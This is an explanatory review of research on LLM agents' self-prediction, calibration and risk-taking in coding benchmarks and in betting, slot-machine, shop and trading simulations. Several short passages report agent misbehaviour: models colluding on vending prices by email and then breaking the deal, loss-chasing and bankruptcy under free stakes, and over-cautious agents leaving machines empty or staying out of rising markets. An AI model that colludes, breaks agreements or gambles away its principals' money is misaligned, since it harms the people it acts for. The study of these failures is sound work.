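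A trading simulation by Turtel and colleagues gives some evidence of such extra information. For each test question, the model bought one share of whichever side it thought the market had underpriced, and paid an extra cent for costs. The combined ReMax forecast made a profit of $52 on $433 of purchases, while o1 made $39. Almost all of the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%. When the market was very confident, betting against it worked no better than chance. The simulation assumes that a share was always for sale near the last quoted price, which real traders can't count on.

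### From news questions to an agent's own actions

Good calibration on public events may not carry over to the risks of an agent's own actions, partly because those risks may have a different base rate. Bereket and Leskovec trained models on equal numbers of genes with and without strong effects, although strong effects are rare. If only 5% of genes had them, a 50% forecast that was calibrated on the balanced data would correspond to a real chance of 5%, and a 90% forecast to about 32%. An agent trained on newsworthy questions could be just as far off about routine actions that almost never fail.

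Very small risks are a particular problem because training often limits how small a forecast can be. The gene model could state only whole percentages from 1% to 99%, and *Future-as-Label* keeps forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. If an action has a 0.01% chance of ruin, taking it 1,000 times carries about a 10% risk of ruin. An agent that can't state less than 0.1% would put that risk at 63%.

Limiting the penalty instead of the forecast creates the opposite error. Ye and colleagues' version of the logarithmic score treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when calculating the penalty. They prove that this makes the score improper, because when an event's true probability is below 0.1%, a forecast of zero scores higher on average than a forecast of the true probability.

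An agent can also influence the events it forecasts. If its only reward were the Brier score for predicting its own success, certain failure would score as well as certain success, since both are perfectly predictable. Damani and colleagues' correctness term removes the incentive to fail predictably when a model gives a single answer. An agent that works over many steps would need a task reward large enough to do the same.

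The trading simulation comes closest to testing how a trained forecaster would act on its own probabilities, but it penalized miscalibration only lightly. Every bet was a single share, so an exaggerated probability could change which side the model bet on but not the size of the bet. Under Kelly betting, where the stake grows with the estimated edge, an overestimate of five percentage points can cancel the benefit of a real edge, and the combined ReMax forecast had an average calibration error of about six points.

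## Whether language model agents know when they will fail

An agent that forecasts court rulings well may still misjudge its own chance of fixing a software bug. It needs an estimate of that chance before it starts any task where failure would have serious consequences. Researchers have mostly tested such predictions on coding, because automatic tests can show whether the agent succeeded.

### Predictions before the work

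Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. In the first, each model read 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark and estimated the probability that it could solve each one in a single attempt. It then attempted the problems separately. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that reasoning models could not solve a problem before giving an estimate.

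Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt included a warning that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Most models were better than chance at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they would fail, but more capable models were generally no better at this. The Claude family was a partial exception. Its more capable models were less overconfident and seemed better at making this distinction, but most Claude models were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

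### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, a model received nine contracts one at a time, each for one BigCodeBench problem, and could accept or decline each contract. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one lost $1, and declining cost nothing. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the model's input, so it could learn from them without any change to its weights.

Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They used every possible sequence of nine solvable or unsolvable problems (2⁹ = 512), so half of all contracts were solvable. A model that accepts or declines every contract earns nothing on average, while one with perfect self-knowledge would earn 50 cents per contract.

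The models differed widely in how they responded to failure. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved substantially, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model became calibrated, and even at the ninth contract the average stated chance of success was above 50%. Some models failed to adjust even though the instructions had told them to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence.

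The models that made money did so mainly by declining more often, and their discrimination improved only slightly. The average profit per contract in dollars is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of solvable contracts accepted} - \text{share of unsolvable contracts accepted})$$

Suppose a model states a 95% chance of success for 60% of the solvable problems and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and 75% for the rest. Its discrimination is 0.65. If it accepts any contract with a stated chance above 50%, it accepts them all and earns nothing. If a few losses lead it to require 90%, it accepts 60% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and earns an average of 15 cents per contract offered. Declining at random would not have helped, because the model would have turned down equal shares of both kinds. Its stated probabilities and discrimination stayed the same, but its slight ability to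 tell the problems apart had no effect on its choices until it raised its cut-off.

Over a longer series, the hot stove effect could leave some models too cautious, because they learn nothing from the contracts they decline.

### Sound decisions from inflated probabilities

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions followed from their stated probabilities. For each level of profit so far, they looked for the cut-off that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and these cut-offs accounted for nearly all decisions. They then worked out how much each model valued money. At its cut-off p, a model with wealth w should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility function u satisfies

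$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Suppose a model with no profit needs an 80% chance of success before it will risk losing a dollar to gain one. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. Every model was risk-averse by this measure, which is why a small drop in stated confidence could lead to many more refusals. The researchers concluded that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated probabilities, but that those probabilities were too high.

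The decisions clearly tracked the stated probabilities, but this is a fairly weak test of rationality. Any cut-off between 0 and 1 produces a utility function that rises with wealth, so that part of the test could hardly fail. A model that accepts almost everything also fits a low cut-off trivially. And each model wrote its probability and its decision in the same one-line reply, so the two were likely to agree.

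The models were told to maximise profit, and at even stakes the right cut-off for a calibrated agent is 50%. A model that requires 80% may look risk-averse either because it is averse to losses or because it is discounting its own inflated estimates. Its choices fit both explanations, and Shen and Dayan similarly could not fully separate risk aversion from pessimism in their mice.

### Estimates during and after the work

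In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported in software projects. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task and estimated its chance of success after each call. Most models' estimates did not improve as they learned more about a task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Discrimination was significantly better after submission than after the first tool call for only four of the ten models. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they later solved and slowly on tasks they later failed, so their discrimination rose at first and then fell below its starting level. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

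In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested newer models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent built on the same model predicted whether the first would succeed. When the second agent made its prediction before the work began, it could read the project's files but not run any code. When it judged the work afterwards, it could also read the proposed fix. In another version of this later review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

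| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Discrimination before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

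All three models were slightly worse at telling successes from failures after reading the finished fix than before starting work, though with 100 tasks the differences are not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix draws attention away from how hard the task is. All nine sets of predictions in the table had worse Brier scores than predicting the model's overall success rate for every task.

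GPT and Gemini were also overconfident about each other's fixes, so a model's preference for its own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. A second opinion wouldn't have helped much either. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

The agents' confidence tended to fall as they worked, but about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% three quarters of the way through, and the drop was slightly larger when the attempt succeeded. A supervisor who stopped runs when confidence fell would have stopped many that were going to succeed.

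Estimates made during a run can also look more informative than they are. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that successful and failed attempts tend to differ in length, so if researchers pool the estimates from all steps, a score based only on the step number can discriminate between success and failure as well as a real signal. In a small test on simulated household tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters had a pooled discrimination of 0.78, yet at the start it gave every task a 50% chance of success.

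### What looking for bugs changes

In one of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, an attempted fix added a missing identifier to a library catalogue's list of fields but failed. The ordinary reviewer had estimated an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs had estimated 25% after finding that a later function would drop the field anyway.

On average, the bug-finding prompt reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, it lowered confidence almost equally on successes and failures, so it mostly made all the estimates lower. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered confidence more on failures, which would be a real improvement, but these differences were not statistically significant. The prompt also raised GPT's cost per review from $0.23 to $0.52.

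Relabelling the ordinary reviews worked better for GPT. *Platt scaling*, which fits a smooth curve from stated probabilities to observed success rates, reduced the calibration error to 0.01. This probably overstates how well the method would work on new tasks. On 100 new tasks, chance alone would typically put the observed success rate about 4 percentage points away from the true one, so such a small error suggests that the researchers fitted and tested the curve on the same tasks. The corrected forecasts would also probably all be fairly close to 35%, much like those of the base-rate forecaster, because the discrimination was only 0.58.

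### Faulty tests and newer models

If a benchmark rejects correct solutions, a model will look more overconfident than it is. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so these faults could account for up to 16 percentage points of the overconfidence in Barkan and colleagues' third experiment. They would also make discrimination look worse, because the tests count some successes as failures.

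The other experiments used different benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, faulty tests would have to be extremely common to explain the whole gap. Gemini's average prediction of 77% would be right only if 55 of its 78 failures were correct solutions that the tests rejected. Any BigCodeBench problems with faulty tests are probably concentrated among the 193 that every model failed, which supplied half of the contracts. But the contracts paid for passing the tests, so a model that lost money had reason to lower its estimates even if the tests were faulty.

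Tests on more recent models found the same pattern. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on tasks they would carry out by typing commands into a terminal. One was GLM-5.2, a large open model. The other two, Qwen3.5-9B and a model trained from it, Tmax-9B, are small enough to run on a consumer device.

| Model | TBLite, actual | TBLite, predicted | Terminal-Bench 2.1, actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1, predicted |
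|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

Faulty tests can explain only part of this. GLM-5.2 solved 92% of the TBLite tasks at least once in 32 attempts, so at most 8% of the tasks can have tests that reject every correct solution.

GLM-5.2 is the best calibrated of the three, but on TBLite this is mainly because it succeeds more often. The models' average predictions there are within 9 points of each other, but their success rates differ by 31 points. On one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The two small models' Brier scores on TBLite were between 0.30 and 0.40, worse than if they had always answered 50%.

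None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show whether the most capable agents are now better at predicting their own failures.

### When an attempt pays

An agent can use its estimate to decide whether to act. If success brings a gain r, failure costs c and declining brings nothing, an attempt with success probability p is worth pr − (1 − p)c on average. This is positive when

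$$p > \frac{c}{r+c}$$

If a failure would lose as much as a success would gain, the agent should attempt any task it has more than a 50% chance of completing. If a failure would lose nine times as much, the chance needs to be above 90%.

Overconfidence does much more harm when the stakes are high. The model in the earlier example solved only two thirds of the problems for which its estimated chance of success was 95%. At a required chance of 90%, it would attempt all of those problems, and each attempt would lose an average of 2.33 times the gain from a success.

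In an earlier post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut applied this rule to the models' stated probabilities instead of letting the models decide. At even stakes, when GPT-4.1 could solve half the problems, its estimates were so high that the rule accepted every contract and earned nothing. Using the actual results, the researchers then found that the most profitable cut-off was 97%, which earned about 10 cents per contract, far below the 50 cents that perfect self-knowledge would earn.

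Moving the cut-off helps only when the tasks are neither too hard nor too easy. In the earlier example, if the model can solve fewer than a third of the problems, even those it rates at 95% lose money on average, so it should decline everything. If it can solve more than about 64%, even those it rates at 75% make money on average, so it should accept everything. The stated probabilities affect the best choice only between these limits. Barkan and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, which beat accept-all or decline-all rules only over a fairly narrow range of difficulty.

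### Weighing failure by its consequences

A working agent often has more options than attempting or declining a whole task. The stakes may also differ greatly from one step to the next, so some designers set a separate threshold for each action.

PRISM, a system by Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, decides when an assistant should offer help without being asked. It estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that the user would accept an offer. It speaks only if the second is at least

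$$\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + P(\text{need}) \times \text{cost of missed help}}$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, an assistant that is sure the user needs help requires a 50% chance that the user will accept it, while one that puts the chance of need at 25% requires an 80% chance of acceptance. When the estimated chance of acceptance is close to the threshold, the assistant reasons again, more slowly.

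On 233 recorded episodes, 22.9% of PRISM's offers were unwanted, compared with 50.2% for an earlier system for the same job. Much of that improvement may come from PRISM's newer language model, which had a rate of 26.7% on its own. PRISM's clearer advantage over that model was that it offered help in 99% of the cases where users wanted it, compared with 74%. In a separate test with uncalibrated estimates of need, a fixed threshold of 50% worked better than the one derived from costs. A formula that uses the estimates more precisely can be more sensitive to errors in them.

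Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, add the option of checking first. Suppose an agent has stored a customer's address, and there is a 10% chance that it is out of date. Declining to ship costs $10, and a check costs $1 and is right 95% of the time. If the agent checks, it ships when the check confirms the address and declines otherwise. The best choice then depends on how much a wrong delivery would cost:

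- below about $25, the agent should ship without checking;
- between about $25 and $1,520, it should check first;
- above that, it should decline without checking, because even a confirmed address is too risky.

An agent that put the chance of an outdated address at only 2% would ship unchecked up to about $88.

The AMV-Guard system estimates how likely each relevant memory is to be wrong and checks it only if the result could change the agent's decision. Recalibration reduced the error of its estimates from 0.319 to 0.082. In a simulated phone environment, the system let through no harmful actions caused by bad memories, and its checks used 33.9% fewer resources than those of a simpler policy with the same information. About 7% of runs still caused harm because the agent could also misunderstand the request or plan badly. A reduced version worked less well in a second environment. It let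 harmful actions through in 7.9% of cases, compared with 19% without checks, but the agent completed 28% of its tasks instead of 35.5%.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to every tool call. It multiplies the estimated probability of failure by the size of the consequences. It then either runs the action directly, checks it, tries it in an isolated copy of the environment or asks a person for approval, whichever has the lowest combined total of resources used and remaining risk. In simulated runs of 20 actions, ranking actions only by their chance of failure led to a serious failure in 14.75% of runs. CASEL cut this to 7.02% with the same amount of computation. A simpler rule that ranked actions by probability times consequence did slightly better, at 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of actions to a person, compared with 8.7% for CASEL.

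Limiting the total risk per run made things worse, raising the rate to 11.82%, because the agent spent effort checking low-risk actions once it had used up its allowance. The simulation relies on assumptions about how well each safeguard works, such as that human approval prevents 96% of failures, so the results can be used to compare rules under those assumptions but not to predict how much harm real agents would cause.

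Consequence weighting alone does not protect against overconfidence. When Zhang and colleagues halved the estimated failure probabilities, CASEL's rate of serious failures rose to 16.6%. In the coding tests, Gemini 3 Pro understated the risk by even more. The average estimated chance of failure in its final reviews was 23%, but the true rate was 78%.

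## Language model agents managing money over long simulations

An agent that manages money has to estimate probabilities, decide how much to risk, and continue with whatever is left. Researchers test this with simulations of betting seasons, slot machines, shops and share portfolios, some of which cover a year. Agents mostly lost money in the betting and trading tests. Models released since mid-2026 have done much better in the simulated shops, where the best one now beats a sensible fixed rule.

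### A season of football bets

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives language model agents a bankroll of £220 to bet on the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League. On each of 120 matchdays, the agent sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds. It can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or on more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It can also write and run prediction programs, using three decades of results and detailed player statistics, and it receives new data after every matchday. A season takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls.

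The reward for each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, so the best strategy is the Kelly rule. If a winning bet pays back o times the stake and wins with probability p, the rule stakes this fraction of the bankroll:

$$f = \frac{p\,o-1}{o-1}$$

If f is negative, the agent has no edge and should not bet. The researchers ran each of five models through the season five times. The last column shows how much worse the agent's logarithmic score was than the market's on the bets it placed.

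| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs | Score gap to the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 0.080 |

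Every model lost money on average. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost the entire bankroll.

### Poor predictions and poor stakes

Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to bad predictions. If the odds contained no bookmaker's margin, the log wealth of an agent betting full Kelly stakes would grow, on average, by the market's logarithmic score minus its own. An agent whose score is 0.016 worse than the market's would therefore lose about 1.6% of its bankroll per bet, and one whose score is 0.080 worse would lose nearly 8%. An agent also bets where its estimate is furthest above the market's, so it tends to pick options it has overestimated, as the drone did with its ten mountain routes.

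One of Claude Opus 4.6's runs shows how a sound staking rule can still lead to too large a bet when the probability estimate is bad. On the opening matchday, newly promoted Burnley played Manchester City, the reigning champions. A bet on Burnley paid 8 times the stake, which implies a 12.5% chance of winning, but the agent's program estimated 40.1%. The full Kelly stake at that probability is 31.5% of the bankroll. The agent staked a quarter of that, £17, and lost. If Burnley's real chance was 15%, the full Kelly stake was only 2.9%, so even the reduced stake was nearly three times that, and an agent that kept making such bets would steadily lose money.

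The agent then rebuilt its program so that its estimates stayed closer to the market's odds. Its bankroll had fallen to £135 but recovered to £219 by the end of the season.

Other runs failed at setting stakes. In seven of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code for the Kelly rule but never called it when placing bets, and in nine it had no principled way of setting stakes. One Gemini agent staked 38% of its bankroll across thirteen bets on the second matchday and later went bankrupt. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for quarter-Kelly stakes but then produced about fifty malformed tool calls in a row. One malformed call placed £251, or 98% of its remaining money, on a single match.

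Better staking would have prevented some of these collapses, but it probably wouldn't have produced a profit, because an agent that overestimates its edge by enough loses money even if it applies the Kelly formula correctly.

The agents often noticed their errors without fixing them. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three reviews of its strategy and found that the home teams it had given a 40% chance were winning only about 30% of the time, but it never corrected its program. Agents misjudged draws or long shots in 22 of the 25 runs. Language models are overconfident about coding tasks too, but these agents had a growing record of results they could have used to recalibrate.

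Runs in which the agent kept updating its strategy lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for runs in which it never did. The stronger models also updated more often, so the difference doesn't prove that updating helped.

### How hard the bets were

The odds include a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so a bettor with no edge loses about 5% of every stake on average. GPT-5.4 usually staked 4% to 8% of its bankroll and placed about 115 bets per season. At 4% a bet, the margin alone would cost it about 21% of its bankroll over a season. GPT-5.4 lost less than that on average, though in one run it mostly bet pennies. The size of its loss therefore doesn't show that it picked unusually bad bets.

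It does show that the agent bet too much for the edge it had. The rules require at least one bet on each matchday but allow bets of a penny. Betting a penny on each of the 120 matchdays would have lost at most £1.20, or about 0.5% of the bankroll, a smaller loss than any model's average. An agent that can't beat the market should make these token bets, because its Kelly stake is zero. One GPT-5.4 agent found that its program's logarithmic score was 0.974, slightly worse than the market's 0.971, so it bet a penny at a time on 60% of matchdays.

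Grady and colleagues also tried human strategies. A person with two years' experience with football models spent a week building one and made 5.1% on 39 bets. An AI researcher who was new to betting lost 4.3%. A well-known statistical model from 1997 lost 15.4%, which was better than three of the five language models. These comparisons are weak because each strategy ran for only one season. The winning strategy's own probabilities gave it a 38% chance of losing money on its 39 bets.

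The 25 runs are also limited as evidence because they all bet on the same season's matches, so one surprising result could hurt many runs at once. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 is not statistically significant. When the researchers resampled Claude's daily results to simulate 50,000 seasons, about a third ended in profit.

The agents may also have remembered the results, because their training data extends past the end of the season. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Burnley had lost 3–0, then followed its program anyway. Under the instructions, any agent that didn't follow a rule-based strategy could be banned, and the researchers saw no sign of cheating. Remembered scores would have raised the returns, so they can't explain the losses. They would make a later model's profit harder to interpret.

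Claude Opus 4.6 did better when it had access to a 52-point checklist of good practice written by people with experience at betting funds. Its ordinary runs scored 26.5% on the checklist, while the winning person's strategy scored 73.1%. With access to the checklist, Claude scored 55% and lost only 0.7% on average over three runs. Giving it more than 30 research papers on betting instead did not help.

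### Slot machines and the freedom to choose a stake

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each and a simulated slot machine that paid three times the stake with a probability of 30%. Each bet lost 10% on average, so the Kelly stake was always zero and an agent that knew the odds had no reason to play. The agent could stop at any time. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the agent chose any stake from $5 to $100. The researchers combined each version with 32 prompts, which could include information about the odds, a hint at hidden patterns, or an instruction to set a target balance.

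With fixed stakes, each model went bankrupt in between 0% and 3.1% of its games. When the models chose their own stakes, the rates ranged from 5% to 72%. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, rose from 0.4% to 72.3%.

Bet size could explain part of this gap. A player who stakes $10 must lose at least ten times to go bankrupt, while one who stakes $100 can go bankrupt in one round. Lee and colleagues therefore compared a fixed stake with a choice of any stake up to the same amount, using three models and maximum stakes of $10, $30, $50 and $70. Bankruptcy was still more common at every maximum when the models could choose, by 7 to 45 percentage points on average across the models. GPT-4o-mini, tested with all 32 prompts, went bankrupt in 15% to 18% of games at the three higher maximums when it could choose, and in at most 5% when it had to stake the maximum.

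Some players with a fixed stake may avoid bankruptcy because they have too little money left to place another bet. A player who starts with $100 has $30 left after losing one $70 bet, or $10 left after losing three $30 bets. This can't account for the gaps at $10 and $50, because those stakes divide evenly into $100.

A further test with Llama-3.1-8B separated the choice of a stake from the chance to change it:

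| Rule | Bankruptcy rate |
|---|---|
| Stake fixed at $70 | 2% |
| Agent picks one stake up to $70 and keeps it | 5% |
| Agent picks a new stake up to $70 each round | 85% |
| Agent picks a new stake up to its whole balance each round | 80% |

The agent usually stopped after its first loss if it couldn't change its stake, but played about 16 rounds if it could. Many small losing bets can cost as much as a few large ones. In a similar comparison, Llama bet in only 56 of 100 games with a fixed stake, so some of the gap between fixed and variable stakes comes from games in which it never played.

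Asking a model to set its own target also raised the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36% in a separate game with several losing gambles. In about half of the games, the models raised their targets during play. Telling a model to maximise its reward did not raise the bankruptcy rate in this game. In the slot machine game, explicitly telling models to maximise expected value reduced the effect of free stakes in every model given that instruction.

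"Addiction" is too strong a word for these results. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only for behaviour that resembles clinical signs of problem gambling, and they make no claim about craving or withdrawal. Addiction also develops over time, but each game started with nothing carried over from earlier ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether repeated gambling across games changes a model's behaviour.

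"Loss chasing" is a fairer description, though the researchers' measure of it rises partly because a loss shrinks the balance. After a loss, the share of its balance that a model staked rose by 58% on average when it could choose its stake and by 10% when the stake was fixed. If a player loses $30 out of $100 and stakes $30 again, that share rises from 30% to 43%, an increase of 43%, even though the bet is the same. The sharp rise in bankruptcies when Llama could change its stake is stronger evidence. All six models are old and mostly small by late-2026 standards, so we can infer little about current agents from the rates.

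### Running simulated shops

Running a shop is a more forgiving test than betting in a market, because a competent owner can expect to make money. In Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It sets prices, orders stock, negotiates with suppliers who may be dishonest, and deals with late deliveries and refund requests. The score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimated by calculation, not from the results of human play, that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites this estimate and notes that even the top models achieve only a small fraction of it.

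Newer models haven't always done better. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (May 2026) reported that this model did much worse on Vending-Bench than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In a later test, three models ran competing vending machines. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models had begun to coordinate their prices by email, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. The $11,182 balance can't be compared directly with the $63,000 estimate, because competition between machines affects prices and sales.

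Two larger simulations give a clearer view of models released since mid-2026. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models ¥100,000 each to run up to four online stores for a simulated year. About a quarter of the suppliers turn fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of ¥1.43 million over five runs, about 14 times its starting money. The best open model, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, finished with about 4.2 times its starting money. Some of the researchers are on the team that makes Qwen, but outsiders can check the ranking because the code is public and the simulation's customers and supplier decisions follow fixed rules.

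Four of the 18 models went bankrupt in some of their runs. When agents bought the same item again from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of learning to bargain for lower prices as the year went on.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with a fixed rule for running 20 vending machines over 180 days. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and cannot see customer demand directly. Stock takes about three days to arrive at a shared warehouse, and sending someone to refill a machine costs 35 yuan. The fixed rule estimates demand from the last 30 days, orders enough to balance lost sales against waste, and refills the machines weekly. The table shows final assets, including unsold stock at cost. Each model's figures are averages over three runs.

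| Agent | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation across runs | Stock wasted | Shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | 0.60% | 89% |
| Fixed rule | 211 | – | 0.17% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | 0.27% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | 1.85% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | 0.16% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | 0.60% | 42% |

All 15 runs made a profit, but only the three GPT-6.1 Sol runs beat the fixed rule. Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided small losses on unsold stock but gave up much larger gains from sales. Its machines stood completely empty on a quarter of days, even when the warehouse held the right products. It had the least waste and the smallest spread of results of the five models, so it would look the most prudent by either measure.

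The failures were often practical. One Kimi agent repeatedly ordered the same bundle of 21 products, although some weren't selling. It ordered 80 more units of one of these slow sellers when the warehouse already held 2,158. A DeepSeek agent paid 35 yuan to refill a machine that had earned only 5 yuan since the previous visit. A GLM agent tried to send out more units than it had, corrected the error, and made the same mistake five days later. All five models' profits grew more slowly towards the end of the simulation than near the beginning.

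The clearest improvement is that newer agents can run a simulated business for months without losing track of the task. In eight of the 25 *KellyBench* runs, the agent declared the season over while it was still going on. But the newer agents' results don't show that they judge risk better. The fixed rule in *AutoVend* multiplies its money more than fivefold, so an agent can make a profit with a fairly poor strategy. In the football market, even a good forecaster may have no bet worth making. The *KellyBench* results include no model newer than GPT-5.4, so they don't show whether the agents that do well in shops would also know when to stop betting.

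### Profits in trading contests

Trading contests usually rank agents by their return over a few weeks or months, which reflects both skill and exposure to the market. If the market rises by 20%, an agent with 80% of its money in an index fund earns 16% without any skill at choosing shares. Investors call this exposure *beta* and call any return it doesn't explain *alpha*.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) describes a test designed to prevent agents from seeing future prices or news. Some agents beat a fund that tracks the US market, but the shares they bought did no better than randomly chosen shares from the same industries. These agents also earned as much when they weren't given news headlines. A year of trading, with one run per model, was too little to tell most of the models apart, so a contest lasting a few weeks has almost no chance of identifying the best one.

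Agents can also misjudge how much they are risking when several bets depend on the same event. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, asked GPT-5.5 to divide a portfolio among 51 stocks every hour. The agent repeatedly tried to put 160% of the portfolio into GOOGL and GOOG, two classes of stock in the same company, whose prices had a correlation of 0.994. It justified each by its recent rise and rarely mentioned that the two would fall together. A separate risk program cut the combined position to below 11%.

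### Memory, caution and missed gains

An agent can record its losses and broken limits and read the record before its next decision. Xue tested this with five models that made 52 weekly decisions about a US share index, bitcoin and ether. A risk program reduced or blocked positions that exceeded its limits. In one version, the agent received reports of these interventions and a summary of earlier ones, and in another it received neither.

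With the reports, interventions became less frequent during the run. In the first 13 weeks, the risk program stepped in every week for all five models. In the last 13, it stepped in during nine weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and ten for each of the others. The comparison with agents that received no reports is less encouraging:

| Model | Positions reduced, with reports | Positions reduced, without | Return, with reports | Return, without |
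|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 119 | 113 | −23.2% | −31.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 | 121 | −30.8% | −24.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 113 | 121 | −12.5% | −30.6% |
| GLM-5 | 120 | 115 | −30.6% | −29.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 129 | 144 | −16.9% | −26.6% |

The reports reduced the number of corrected positions for only three of the five models, and all five lost money with or without the reports. The agents without reports also planned smaller positions later in the run, so market conditions or falling balances may partly explain the drop in interventions. Each version was run only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Xue also found that false risk reports could make agents more conservative without the same benefits, so a cautious reaction isn't evidence that an agent has learned from its own mistakes.

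Memory can also make agents too cautious. *LiveMACE* (2026) reports that a persistent memory reduced the worst losses for every model tested, but didn't consistently raise returns. The agents stored rules such as waiting for confirmation and not chasing rising prices. These rules protected their money in flat or falling markets, but kept them from buying during a steady rise. Like a learner under the hot stove effect, an agent that stays out of the market may keep a rule that no longer suits current conditions. But the agent can still see the prices and work out what it missed, which should make the rule easier to correct.

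Records of agents trading in live markets offer less support for memory. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers six months of trading by two large groups of agents. Those that wrote to memory more often tended to make somewhat less money, with a correlation of −0.20. Losing agents may write more notes, so this doesn't show that memory caused the losses. But the notes were often poor. Most memory operations were attempts to shorten the memory file, and 40% of these made it longer.

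A fixed rule that closes a position at a set loss or gain worked better in the same record, mainly because it limited the largest losses. The rule doesn't require the agent to learn anything, but the software has to apply it correctly. During one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without this protection.

### Measuring prudence

A high final balance can come from one lucky bet. GPT-5.4's best football run turned £220 into about £295, but it included an £8.64 bet that paid back £86.40. If that bet had lost and nothing else had changed, the run would have finished at about £209, a loss of 5%.

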